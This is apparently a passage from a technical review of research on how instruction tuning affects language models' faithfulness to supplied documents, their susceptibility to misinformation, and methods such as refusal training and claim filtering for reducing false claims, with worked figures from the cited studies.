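The first term measures agreement with a reference answer. The second is faithfulness for document tasks and the instruction-following score for other requests. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on the 8,000 winning answers. In a stricter version, they sampled twice as many answers, replaced GPT-4 with ChatGPT as the judge of instruction following, and kept only 2,000 answers.

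| Training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, full sentences | Faithfulness, short extracts | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixture | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixture, then RESET | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixture, then stricter RESET | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

(For the first RESET model the paper prints 0.85 for full sentences, but its three scores average 0.88.)

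The score for short extracts requires the whole answer to appear word for word in the passages. A chatty reply fails even when its content is correct, which probably explains most of Vicuna's score of 0.10.

RESET's results are encouraging but somewhat circular, because the same metrics were used to select the training answers and to evaluate the final model. The model did equally well on datasets it hadn't trained on, such as one of Wikipedia summaries (0.95, up from 0.80 with the mixture). This rules out memorized answers, but the model may have learned a style that scores well on the metrics, such as near-verbatim copying.

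### Why faithful examples can stop working

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that many training examples that pair a document with a supported answer eventually make a model less faithful to the text it is given. They tuned three base models on three common instruction datasets and tested them throughout training with requests that contradict what a model has learned. Some requests included a passage stating a false fact, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. Others asked the model to change the ending of a well-known saying, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The models scored by following the prompt instead of their memory.

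During training on the Tülu data, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data. Scores on ordinary benchmarks kept rising long after it, so a developer watching only those benchmarks would not have noticed the decline.

Goyal and colleagues used the Alpaca data to rule out two simple explanations for the decline. It persisted on questions about capitals after they removed every training example that mentioned a country or capital, so practice on those facts wasn't the cause. It also persisted when they kept only the examples with an input text, about 30% of the data, so the examples without one weren't the cause either. Even training on SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage always contains the exact answer, led to a decline.

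The decline depended on whether the model needed the text to predict the answer. If a passage mentions that someone called Emmy played the violin, the model can only learn this from the passage, but a model that already knows Einstein played the violin can ignore a passage that mentions it and still predict the answer. Goyal and colleagues measured the need for the text by how improbable the answer was without it. After they removed the quarter of the Alpaca examples with the most predictable answers, the decline almost disappeared, though benchmark scores were lower.

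They explain the rise and fall with a one-layer network. Leaving out a minor term, the score of each possible answer *y* is

$$z_y = \sigma_c\, u_y^\top v_c + \sigma_s\, u_y^\top v_s$$

Here *σ* is the network's attention to the document (*c*) or to the subject's name (*s*), *v* is the information it draws from each, and *u* represents the answer. Suppose the document adds 4 times the attention it receives to Lyon's score, and the name "France" adds 4 times the attention it receives to Paris's score. If attention is split evenly, the two cities are equally likely. If the document gets 0.7 and the name gets 0.3, Lyon scores 2.8 and Paris 1.2, which gives Lyon 83% of the probability that the two cities share. With a split of 0.55 and 0.45, Lyon gets 60%.

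Early in training, examples like Emmy's have the highest loss, so they dominate the updates and push attention toward the document. Once the model has learned these, most of the remaining loss comes from examples like Einstein's. The model can lower this loss by paying more attention to the name, and the score for following the document drops again. Goyal and colleagues prove this only for the small network and under simplifying assumptions. In LLaMA 7B, attention to the text did rise and then fall during training on Alpaca, but they don't claim this caused the change in behavior.

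This finding complicates the advice to train a model only on answers it can already give. When the prompt includes the document, the model learns to use it from answers it could not have given otherwise. Training on answers it could already give eventually leads it to ignore the document. A developer who kept only those answers would remove the most useful examples from a document-based dataset.

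Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found, in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, that tuned models can become worse at using text the user provides. According to the 2024 version of their paper, requests that relied on such text were rare in all three instruction datasets they examined, and marking these requests during training improved performance on reading tasks. Rarity can't fully explain the decline that Goyal and colleagues saw, since that decline also occurred when every example had an input text.

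Another remedy is to add training passages that contradict the model's knowledge, paired with answers that follow the passages. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses such examples to make a model rely more on retrieved text. When Goyal and colleagues added such examples to Alpaca, in a quantity equal to 10% of the dataset, the model followed altered biographies much more often but altered sayings no more often. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, perhaps because SQuAD's answers agree with the facts and the new examples had discouraged factual answers.

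### Documents that are wrong

Examples of this kind train a model to repeat the claims in its documents, even when they are false. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, measured how often models do this. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a persuasive paragraph supporting a wrong option. For example, Delaware was the first US state, but the paragraph for that question supports Virginia because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607.

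The measure counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the paragraph:

$$\text{susceptibility} = \frac{\text{known questions on which the model adopts the false answer}}{\text{all known questions}}$$

If a model answers 300 questions correctly and then switches to the false option on 210 of them, its susceptibility is 70%. The table compares base models with their tuned versions when the paragraph is in the same message as the question.

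| Model | Yes/no questions, base → tuned | Natural Questions, base → tuned | TruthfulQA, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62% → 82% | 47% → 67% | 30% → 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 85% | 45% → 88% | 22% → 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% → 83% | 73% → 79% | 33% → 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% → 76% | 43% → 55% | 23% → 35% |

The tuned models were more susceptible in nearly every case. Susceptibility also depended on who appeared to supply the paragraph. All four base models adopted the false answer most often when the paragraph appeared as an earlier reply by the assistant. After tuning, three of the four did so most often when it came from the user in a separate message. On Natural Questions, tuning made Llama 3 8B more susceptible to the user's paragraph (from 52% to 77%) but less susceptible to the assistant's (from 66% to 47%).

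Han and colleagues told the models to answer "based on the document", so a model that picked Virginia arguably followed instructions. They also tried telling the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On Natural Questions, this reduced GPT-4o's susceptibility by about 69% and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 20%, but hardly affected the four open models. A stronger model can apparently follow a document by default and still reject it when allowed to, which the small ones mostly failed to do. The comparison with base models also can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the developers of the released models may have used other kinds of training after it and haven't disclosed their data.

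Goyal and colleagues would count the choice of Virginia as a success, while Han and colleagues count it as a failure. Their findings are compatible because Llama 2 still relied on the prompt slightly more at the end of training than at the start. Which behavior is better depends on the request. A summary of the old guidebook should include its claim that Dar es Salaam is the capital, but a model should not send someone there to visit the government.

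A training answer could serve both readers by attributing the claim and correcting it, for example by saying that the guidebook calls Dar es Salaam the capital but the capital is now Dodoma. None of these experiments trained a model on such answers. A metric that checks every claim against the document would count the correction as unsupported, so a developer who filtered the data by that metric might well delete the answer.

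## Whether training on cautious answers reduces false claims

Many requests come without a document, and some documents lack the answer. In these cases, a model should say when it doesn't know or mark the claims it is unsure of. Developers can try to teach this by including cautious answers in the training data. Letting the teacher model admit ignorance, as in FANNO's cautious answers, isn't enough, because its admissions reflect gaps in its own knowledge rather than the student's. Kang and colleagues found in their trivia experiment that the training data must pair refusals with questions the student can't answer.

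### Three ways to add caution

Suppose a training answer correctly states that Dar es Salaam is a port and says when it stopped being the capital. The base model can recall the first fact but not the second.

| Change | Resulting training answer |
|---|---|
| None | It is a port on the Indian Ocean. It was the capital until 1974. |
| Replace the answer with a refusal | I don't know. |
| Append a statement of certainty | It is a port on the Indian Ocean. It was the capital until 1974. I am unsure. |
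| Append a note on the doubtful claims | It is a port on the Indian Ocean. It was the capital until 1974. I am not sure that it was the capital until 1974. |

The refusal omits a claim that the model can recall. The statement of certainty keeps every claim but doesn't identify which one the reader should check, whereas the note does. Both additions leave the date in the training answer, so the student model is still trained to produce a claim it can't recall, and the interference that Kaplan and colleagues measured should still occur.

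None of these changes reliably catches a false answer that the base model would give anyway, such as that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania.

### Refusals in place of unknown answers

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested training models on refusals and on statements of certainty, using short factual and multiple-choice questions. They had base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters answer each training question once. In the refusal version, they kept the correct answers to questions the model got right and replaced the rest with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is impossible to know." They then trained each model for one epoch. When asked what field the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, an ordinarily tuned model answered music, while a model trained with refusals said it did not know.

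The paper reports the share of questions each model answered and its accuracy on those, from which the numbers of right and wrong answers can be calculated. On ParaRel, a set of questions about facts such as citizenship and birthplaces, LLaMA 13B with ordinary tuning gave 665 right and 335 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. The model trained with refusals gave 383 right and 57 wrong answers and refused the other 560 questions, so it gave 278 fewer wrong answers but also 282 fewer right ones. The tradeoff was better on topics absent from the training data, where wrong answers fell from 582 to 72 and right ones from 418 to 230.

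Two measures describe how well a model chooses what to refuse:

$$\text{refusal precision} = \frac{\text{refused questions it can't answer}}{\text{all refused questions}}, \qquad \text{refusal recall} = \frac{\text{refused questions it can't answer}}{\text{all questions it can't answer}}$$

Low precision means that the model refuses questions it could answer, and low recall that it guesses when it should refuse. Zhang and colleagues also report how often the base model was right on the questions that the tuned model chose to answer, which gives these counts for the familiar topics:

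| | Base model right | Base model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model answers | 345 | 95 | 440 |
| Tuned model refuses | 70 | 490 | 560 |
| Total | 415 | 585 | 1,000 |

Precision is 490 / 560, or 88%, and recall is 490 / 585, or 84%. By this standard the training worked well.

But the base model's knowledge may be the wrong standard, because ordinary tuning raised the number of right answers from 415 to 665. Even if the ordinarily tuned model got all 440 questions in the top row right, it must also have got at least 225 of the 560 refused questions right. Measured against that model's answers, refusal precision is therefore at most 335 / 560, or 60%.

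According to *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), models refuse too often partly because tuning turns some unknown questions into known ones while the training answer remains "I don't know". Some of the extra right answers may be good guesses, since a person's name often hints at their citizenship, and a refusal would then be defensible. Later methods try to choose more carefully which questions the model should refuse. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), for example, builds its training data from the model's internal beliefs to reduce both excessive refusals and hallucinations.

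### Refusals tied to topics and wording

A model can also learn which topics to refuse without learning to recognize what it knows. OpenLLaMA 3B, the smallest model in the R-Tuning experiments, seems to have done this. On familiar topics, it refused 55% of the ParaRel questions and got 83% of the rest right, while the ordinarily tuned version got 61% of all questions right. On new topics, it refused 59% and got only 44% of the rest right, compared with 39% of all questions for the ordinarily tuned version, so its refusals were not much better than random. LLaMA 13B did far better on new topics. It got 76% of the questions it answered right, compared with 42% for its ordinarily tuned version, so larger models may learn something more general.

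The same 3B model refused 99.9% of questions about invented concepts, such as how long a creature called Leogoteo lives. This test contains no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

According to *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, models also refuse too often because questions that look similar to them can have opposite training answers. For example, if a model can correctly locate one small town but not another, the data pairs the first question with an answer and the second, nearly identical question with a refusal. A model that can't distinguish the two questions may refuse both.

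Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that rewriting a few well-chosen training examples is enough to change a model's behavior. To find the examples with the most effect on whether the model declines to answer, they used influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if an example had slightly more weight in training. In one such example, the question is whether two works are similar music "or not something you know", and the answer describes their similarities anyway.

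Luo and colleagues selected 2.5% of the tuning data in this way and replaced the answers with refusals in varied wording, so that the model wouldn't depend on a single phrase. This raised refusal recall in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, more than rewriting random examples did. Deleting the selected examples, or doubling their weight, had no consistent effect. Removing bad answers apparently doesn't teach a model to refuse, at least when so few are removed. The gains were largest on questions that nobody can answer and on questions with a false premise, the two types used to select the examples. These are easier to recognize from their wording than questions whose answers a particular model hasn't learned.

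When the researchers applied the method to harmful requests, models also began refusing some harmless ones. With one selection of examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 0.52 to 0.25, though its score on another set of harmless requests rose. Safety refusals and refusals of unknown questions can also interfere with each other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), training on safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both.

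A model may also deny the premise of a question instead of admitting ignorance. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked 27 models about Minecraft features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, the cutoff for the pages the models could search. Given retrieved pages that didn't mention copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B replied that this was not a recognized item and would give no protection. The armor exists and gives 4 points. Denying the premise is correct for Leogoteo but wrong for copper horse armor, and a model with no information about either has no basis for telling them apart.

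### Statements of certainty and notes

In the main version of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues kept every correct answer and appended "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the base model had got the question right. They measured the result with average precision, which ranks a model's answers by confidence and is higher when the right ones come first. If three of four answers are right, for example, the score is 92% when the wrong one ranks third and 64% when it ranks first.

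On new ParaRel topics, training on cautious answers raised LLaMA 13B's score for ranking its answers by confidence from 64.1% to 77.3%, but lowered LLaMA 7B's from 78.1% to 74.6%. On familiar MMLU subjects, the 13B model improved from 51.9% to 68.9%. Better ranking helps someone who can discard the doubtful answers, but the model still writes them, so the number of false claims may not fall.

Long answers need a warning for each claim. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, kept people's long answers unchanged and added a note listing the claims the base model was least certain of. They estimated the uncertainty of a claim *C* from the alternatives that the model considered at each token *t*:

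$$u(C) = 1 - \prod_{t \in C} \frac{P_t(\text{same meaning})}{P_t(\text{same meaning}) + P_t(\text{contradiction})}$$

In the claim about Dar es Salaam, the model might give "1974" a probability of 0.2 and other years 0.6 in total. The fraction for that token is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so if nothing else in the claim is in doubt, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Wu and colleagues counted the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the data as doubtful. The note listed an answer's doubtful claims if there were ten or fewer. If there were more, the note described most of the answer as uncertain, and if there were none, it described the answer as reliable.

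Adding the notes to the training data did not make the answers more accurate. After training on a full set of expert-style answers, Llama 3.1 8B wrote biographies in which 49.8% of the claims were true if the training data included the notes and 50.2% if it did not. Across all models and data mixtures, Wu and colleagues found no significant change in truthfulness, as one would expect if the notes only come after an unchanged answer.

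The notes would still be useful if they identified the false claims. To test this, Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the notes flagged and the share of true claims that they did not flag. If a biography has 20 false and 20 true claims, a note that flags 6 of the false ones and 4 of the true ones scores 55%, the average of 30% and 80%. Flagging at random gives 50%. The trained models scored between 48.7% and 55.4%, so their notes identified false claims at best slightly better than chance.

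The models partly learned to flag uncertain claims from the notes, scoring 57 to 72% at flagging those that were uncertain by the formula above. The larger problem is that this uncertainty poorly predicts which claims are false. Even flagging claims by their actual uncertainty scores, with the best possible cutoff, would have scored only 57 to 66% at identifying false ones. Better training on the same notes could therefore improve the warnings only moderately.

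### How ordinary examples undo caution

Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, trained models to refuse when a supplied passage lacks the answer, a condition that is easier to verify than what a model remembers. They paired each question with either its own passage or one on a closely related subject. For example, a question about the 1905 theory of the photoelectric effect might come with a passage about the effect's discovery in 1887. They prompted the model to reply "Not Provided" if the passage was insufficient.

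Training had two stages. In the first, the model only judged whether passages were sufficient. In the second, it was trained to answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, all answerable. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Training | Answerable questions: correct | Unanswerable questions: refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| Judging passages | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| Judging passages, then ordinary questions | 77.0% | 20.9% |
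| Judging passages, then questions with extra instructions | 79.7% | 93.0% |

Training the model to judge passages made it too cautious, and training it on ordinary questions then made it less cautious than it had been at the start. When asked only to judge whether a passage was sufficient, it was still right 66.7% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to ignore the instruction about "Not Provided", because the instruction affected none of its answers to the 300 questions.

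The remedy was to add instructions that did affect the answers, such as ones about length or tense, and to have GPT-4 write answers and check that they followed every instruction. The final model's refusal recall rose from 58% to 93%, while precision stayed at 83%. The model also refused 18.9% of the answerable questions, so with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, precision is 93.0 / (93.0 + 18.9). Recall rose less for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, by 12 and 7 points. The first-stage data and the test questions came from the same dataset, which probably improved the results.

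Most instruction data consists of requests with full answers, much like the 300 ordinary questions. A few refusals in a large dataset may therefore have little effect if all the other examples train the model to answer.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

Benchmarks can also discourage caution. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing because developers optimize them for tests that penalize admitting ignorance. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

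Part of their argument concerns pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. They prove that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided its probabilities match the frequencies in the text reasonably well. The finished model could avoid these errors by refusing to answer, but whether it does depends on whether refusing is rewarded.

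Suppose a right answer earns *r* points, a wrong one costs *c*, and "I don't know" earns *a*. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right should give it if

$$pr - (1-p)c > a, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{a + c}{r + c}$$

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer with invented claims.

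They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question and setting the penalty to match it. With *r* = 1 and *a* = 0, the threshold is *c* / (1 + *c*), so the penalty has to be *t* / (1 − *t*). This is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (For 75% the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The counts from R-Tuning show how much the penalty matters. These are LLaMA 13B's points per 1,000 ParaRel questions:

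| Penalty for a wrong answer | Familiar topics, ordinary tuning | Familiar topics, with refusals | New topics, ordinary tuning | New topics, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 665 | 383 | 418 | 230 |
| 1 | 330 | 326 | −164 | 158 |
| 3 | −340 | 212 | −1,328 | 14 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would reject the cautious model. On familiar topics, that model is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least slightly more harm than a right answer does good. That is plausible for medical advice but not for a trivia quiz.

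Kalai and colleagues show that scoring only right answers favors guessing, but they don't measure how strongly it has shaped actual models. Benchmark scores affect instruction tuning indirectly, when developers use them to choose datasets and decide which version of a model to keep. The effect should be stronger in reinforcement learning, where a reward for right answers alone gives the model the same incentive to guess.

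### Caution after later training

The evidence on whether later training removes caution is mixed. The literature review in *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24%. Thakur and colleagues compared the same models with and without step-by-step thinking. When the models had no retrieved pages, thinking made 8 of 13 significantly less likely to admit that they lacked the answer, and none more likely. Newer and larger models were no better at this. Human raters may contribute to the loss of caution because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. But later training can also add caution, as it did for OLMo 3 7B, which then refused to write far more biographies.

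The direction of the effect probably depends on what later training stages reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" (*a* in the formula above) in reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. Training on example refusals beforehand sometimes improved refusal recall. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also trains a 3-billion-parameter model on refusals before reinforcement learning. One reason for this order is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model already produces at least occasionally, so a model that never says "I don't know" never receives the reward for it.

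## What filtering and rewriting the training answers achieves

Several methods change or select the claims in training answers instead of replacing whole answers with refusals, so that the model still learns to answer but is trained less on stating facts it hasn't learned. The methods differ mainly in who or what writes the text and in how they select what to keep.

### The base model's own answers

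The simplest approach is to have the base model write its own training answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a pilot experiment with Llama 2 7B. The model wrote two sets of biographies of 500 people, one from memory and one with retrieved documents. The documents made its biographies much more accurate, raising its FActScore on test subjects from 39.1 to 55.4. But the model scored only 35.7 after tuning on the set written with documents, compared with 37.9 after tuning on the set written from memory.

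That gap is small for 183 test subjects, but it became much larger with direct preference optimization (DPO), a later training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The score fell to 23.5 when the better answers were document-based biographies and the worse ones were the model's own. It rose to 41.6 when the model wrote both answers from memory and the one with the higher FActScore was treated as better. The base model wrote the from-memory answers here, so unlike those from FANNO's teacher, they could not pass on the habits of a better-trained model.

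The full method, FLAME, applies this to ordinary instruction data. A model first classifies each request by whether it needs facts, as a request for a brief history of coffee does. Requests that don't need facts, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human answers. For the others, the base model is given five similar requests with human answers and then writes ten answers of its own.

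Lin and colleagues applied FLAME to 3,200 requests from Open Assistant, a collection of crowd-written conversations, and tuned Llama 2 70B on the result. The model's FActScore on biographies was 49.5, compared with 44.7 after tuning on the human answers alone. The average biography had 19.5 false claims instead of 26.8, and 19.9 true ones instead of 21.1. On two other sets of factual requests, the score rose by 2.8 points on one and fell by 0.2 on the other. General quality did not decline, with a win rate of 51.2% against the model tuned on the human answers alone.

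FLAME doesn't check the answers, so anything the base model invents stays in the training data. The untuned model scored 53.1 on biographies when it was given five examples first, so even the improved tuning may have made the model less accurate.

### Cutting uncertain claims

Wu and colleagues, who tested notes about uncertain claims, also tried deleting those claims. Their method, UNITcut, removes the most uncertain quarter of the claims in a dataset. A language model then combines each answer's remaining claims into fluent text, or writes an apology if none remain. An answer about Paris might still mention the Eiffel Tower but omit the city's population.

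The UNITcut experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, each trained on eight mixtures of human-written answers, with and without the cuts. UNITcut raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons. With the full set of expert-style answers, the share in biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5% for Llama, but only from 49.6% to 54.4% for Qwen. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore whether the answers were true, judged Llama's answers less informative with UNITcut in all 16 comparisons and Qwen's in 5 of 16.

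The smaller gain for Qwen may be partly due to the cutoff. UNITcut always removes a quarter of the claims, so a model with broader knowledge loses more claims that fall within that knowledge. The uncertainty measure also works poorly for reasoning. If a solution wrongly gives *a* as 3 and then concludes that *a* + 1 is 4, the second step looks certain because it follows from the first. Wu and colleagues therefore used the measure only on requests for information.

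### Selecting whole examples

Rewriting can introduce new faults, which a developer can avoid by selecting examples and leaving their text alone. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, do this with a method called NOVA. The base model answers each request several times, and NOVA computes the familiarity of the example as

$$F = \frac{k/K}{H}, \qquad H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big((2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma\big)$$

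*K* is the number of sampled answers, and *k* is the number in the group whose meaning matches the training answer. If six of ten sampled answers match, *k*/*K* is 0.6. *H* measures how much the sampled answers differ from one another, using the covariance matrix Σ of the model's *d*-dimensional internal representations of them. An example is familiar if the model's answers agree with one another and with the training answer.

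A second model, trained on 3,751 expert-labeled examples, ranks the training examples by quality. NOVA averages the two ranks and keeps the examples with the best average. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B trained on the GPT-4 version of Alpaca. MT-Bench tests how well a model follows general instructions.

| Training examples | Biographies, FActScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9 | 64.3 |
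| Best 5% by quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Best 5% by familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Best 5% by both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting by familiarity alone reduced false claims the most but made the model much worse at following instructions. A likely reason is that two long answers rarely have the same meaning throughout, so the measure may favor short, simple examples. Using both ranks avoided this problem, and the biographies didn't lose detail, averaging 33.8 claims compared with 32.0 for the full dataset.

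Familiarity may not account for all of NOVA's gain. Models trained on 5% of the data, chosen by three other methods that don't measure what the model knows, scored between 46.7 and 47.2 on biographies. These methods achieved more than half of NOVA's improvement over the full dataset. Some of the improvement may come from training on less data, but the main comparison doesn't include a random 5% to test this. NOVA's gain also shrank as the selection grew. With the original Alpaca answers, the model scored 50.3 when trained on 5% of the examples, 45.9 on 15% and 42.4 on all of them.

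### Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite

Becker and colleagues introduced two further methods. Evidence Rewrite, like FLAME, starts with an answer from the base model, which the model then expands. GPT-4o mini splits the expanded answer into claims, compares each claim with Wikipedia passages, and writes a new answer from the supported claims.

Recall Rewrite starts from the original human answer and doesn't check whether it is true. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no knowledge, such as opinions. Each remaining claim then has to pass Becker and colleagues' test of knowledge, with five questions and two replies from the base model to each. If *e* and *d* are the numbers of replies to question *j* that agree with the claim and contradict it, the claim counts as known when

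$$\big|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\big| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\big| \le 2$$

In one example, the human answer states that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Each of the five questions asked for both the city and the year. Seven of the ten replies agreed with the claim, and the other three, each to a different question, named Lwów, Kraków and Lublin. To be kept, a claim needs a reply that agrees on at least two questions and a reply that contradicts it on no more than two. This claim had a reply that agreed on all five questions but a reply that contradicted it on three, so GPT-5 mini deleted it.

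The deletion was arguably a mistake, since nine of the ten replies gave the right year and the rest of the answer already named Warsaw as the capital. A clearer case is the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Recall Rewrite deleted this correct figure because all ten of the model's replies gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

Cases like the Warsaw claim are fairly uncommon. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite deleted for Qwen3-4B-Base, about 5% had at least six replies in agreement. Another 19% had no contradicting reply and failed only because too few replies counted as agreement.

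### Comparing the methods on one base model

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, either unchanged or altered by one of four methods. They tested each model on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, which covers 500 people, places, products and other subjects. About half of the WildHalu subjects have no Wikipedia page, so the checker used Google Search.

| Training answers | WildHalu: FActScore | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: share supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
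|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74.4 | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 74.4 | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNITcut | 79.4 | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 78.3 | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.1 | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

(This FActScore counts refusals as perfect answers, so for biographies the table gives the share of supported claims instead.)

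FLAME brought no improvement here, unlike in the original experiment. The size of the base model may explain the difference, since a 4-billion-parameter model's own answers presumably contain more invented claims than those of Llama 2 70B. Training the same base model on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset didn't solve the problem either. That model scored 77.2 on WildHalu, and only 34.4% of its claims in biographies had support.

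Recall Rewrite had the highest accuracy, but its model made 24% fewer supported claims on WildHalu than the ordinarily tuned model. UNITcut's model made almost as many as the ordinarily tuned one. Judging by the published shares, UNITcut removed about a third of the false claims in biographies and only 18 of the 5,061 true ones, while Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the false claims and 49% of the true ones. For someone who wants as much correct information as possible, UNITcut seems the better method.

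Much of Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies comes from declining to write about difficult subjects. For the 248 people both models wrote about, the ordinarily tuned model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. For these people, Recall Rewrite raised the share of true claims from about 49% to 56%, compared with 36% to 56% overall.

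The refusals were mostly well placed. The Recall Rewrite model refused to write about 248 people whom the ordinarily tuned model did describe. For 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the ordinarily tuned model's claims were true. For example, it described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer. The Recall Rewrite model refused unnecessarily more often on WildHalu. One such refusal was about the blood thinner Lovenox, which the ordinarily tuned model described without error.

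These refusals depend on the training data, where Recall Rewrite had replaced 302 answers with refusals. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of those, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of supported claims in the biographies it did write was 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's. Deleting unknown claims from the other training answers therefore can't explain the whole gain on biographies.

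The model also refused more often on UnknownBench, where half of the questions are unanswerable because they have a false premise or mention something invented. It refused 64%, 66% and 79% of the unanswerable questions in the three parts of the test, up from 57%, 44% and 51% with ordinary tuning. But it refused about twice as many answerable questions too. In the third part, the published precision and recall imply that it refused 47% of them, up from 24%.

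Results with OLMo 3 7B were similar, but the gains were smaller. Recall Rewrite raised the WildHalu score from 75.8 to 82.5, and the share of supported claims in biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%. The developers' finished model, which had gone through two further stages of training, scored lower on WildHalu, at 78.4, but higher on biographies, where 51.8% of its claims were supported. It also made a larger number of supported claims than the Recall Rewrite model on both tests, so later training may reduce false claims while losing less detail. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether the two approaches work better together.

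### False claims or unknown claims

The same comparison can help decide whether false or unknown claims cause the harm. FLAME leaves the base model's errors in the data, while Evidence Rewrite removes those it can detect. Recall Rewrite removes what the model can't recall, whether or not it is true. Evidence Rewrite should do best if false claims are the problem, and Recall Rewrite should do best if unknown claims are.

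Evidence Rewrite beat FLAME by 3.9 points on WildHalu, so removing false claims from a model's own answers helps. Many of those false claims are probably also unknown, though, so FLAME's failure fits both views. Recall Rewrite's lead favors the view that unknown claims cause the harm, since it deletes true claims like the one about dark matter and keeps false ones that the model believes. But Recall Rewrite also starts from human answers and uses a newer model to rewrite them, and much of its lead on biographies comes from refusals.

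*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares filters on the same texts. One filter kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and another kept the claims that a probe classified as true from the model's internal activity. On texts the models had written themselves, the probe let through more errors than the Wikipedia check, but training on the claims it accepted produced more accurate models in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points.

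The researchers also applied probes to the Wikipedia texts, where nearly every claim should be true. Accuracy rose by 6 to 30 points in eight of the nine combinations, and in the ninth the probe rejected every claim. Removing errors can hardly explain such gains, so this is good evidence that true claims can do harm when a model doesn't know them.

Another possible explanation is that the probe favored less detailed claims. In the biographies, the claims that only the probe accepted were usually shorter and less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia check accepted. A model that learns to write "she was a politician" instead of giving the dates of her terms in office will make fewer mistakes, whatever it knows. The probes had also learned from claims labeled with the help of Wikipedia, so they didn't measure the model's knowledge independently of the truth.

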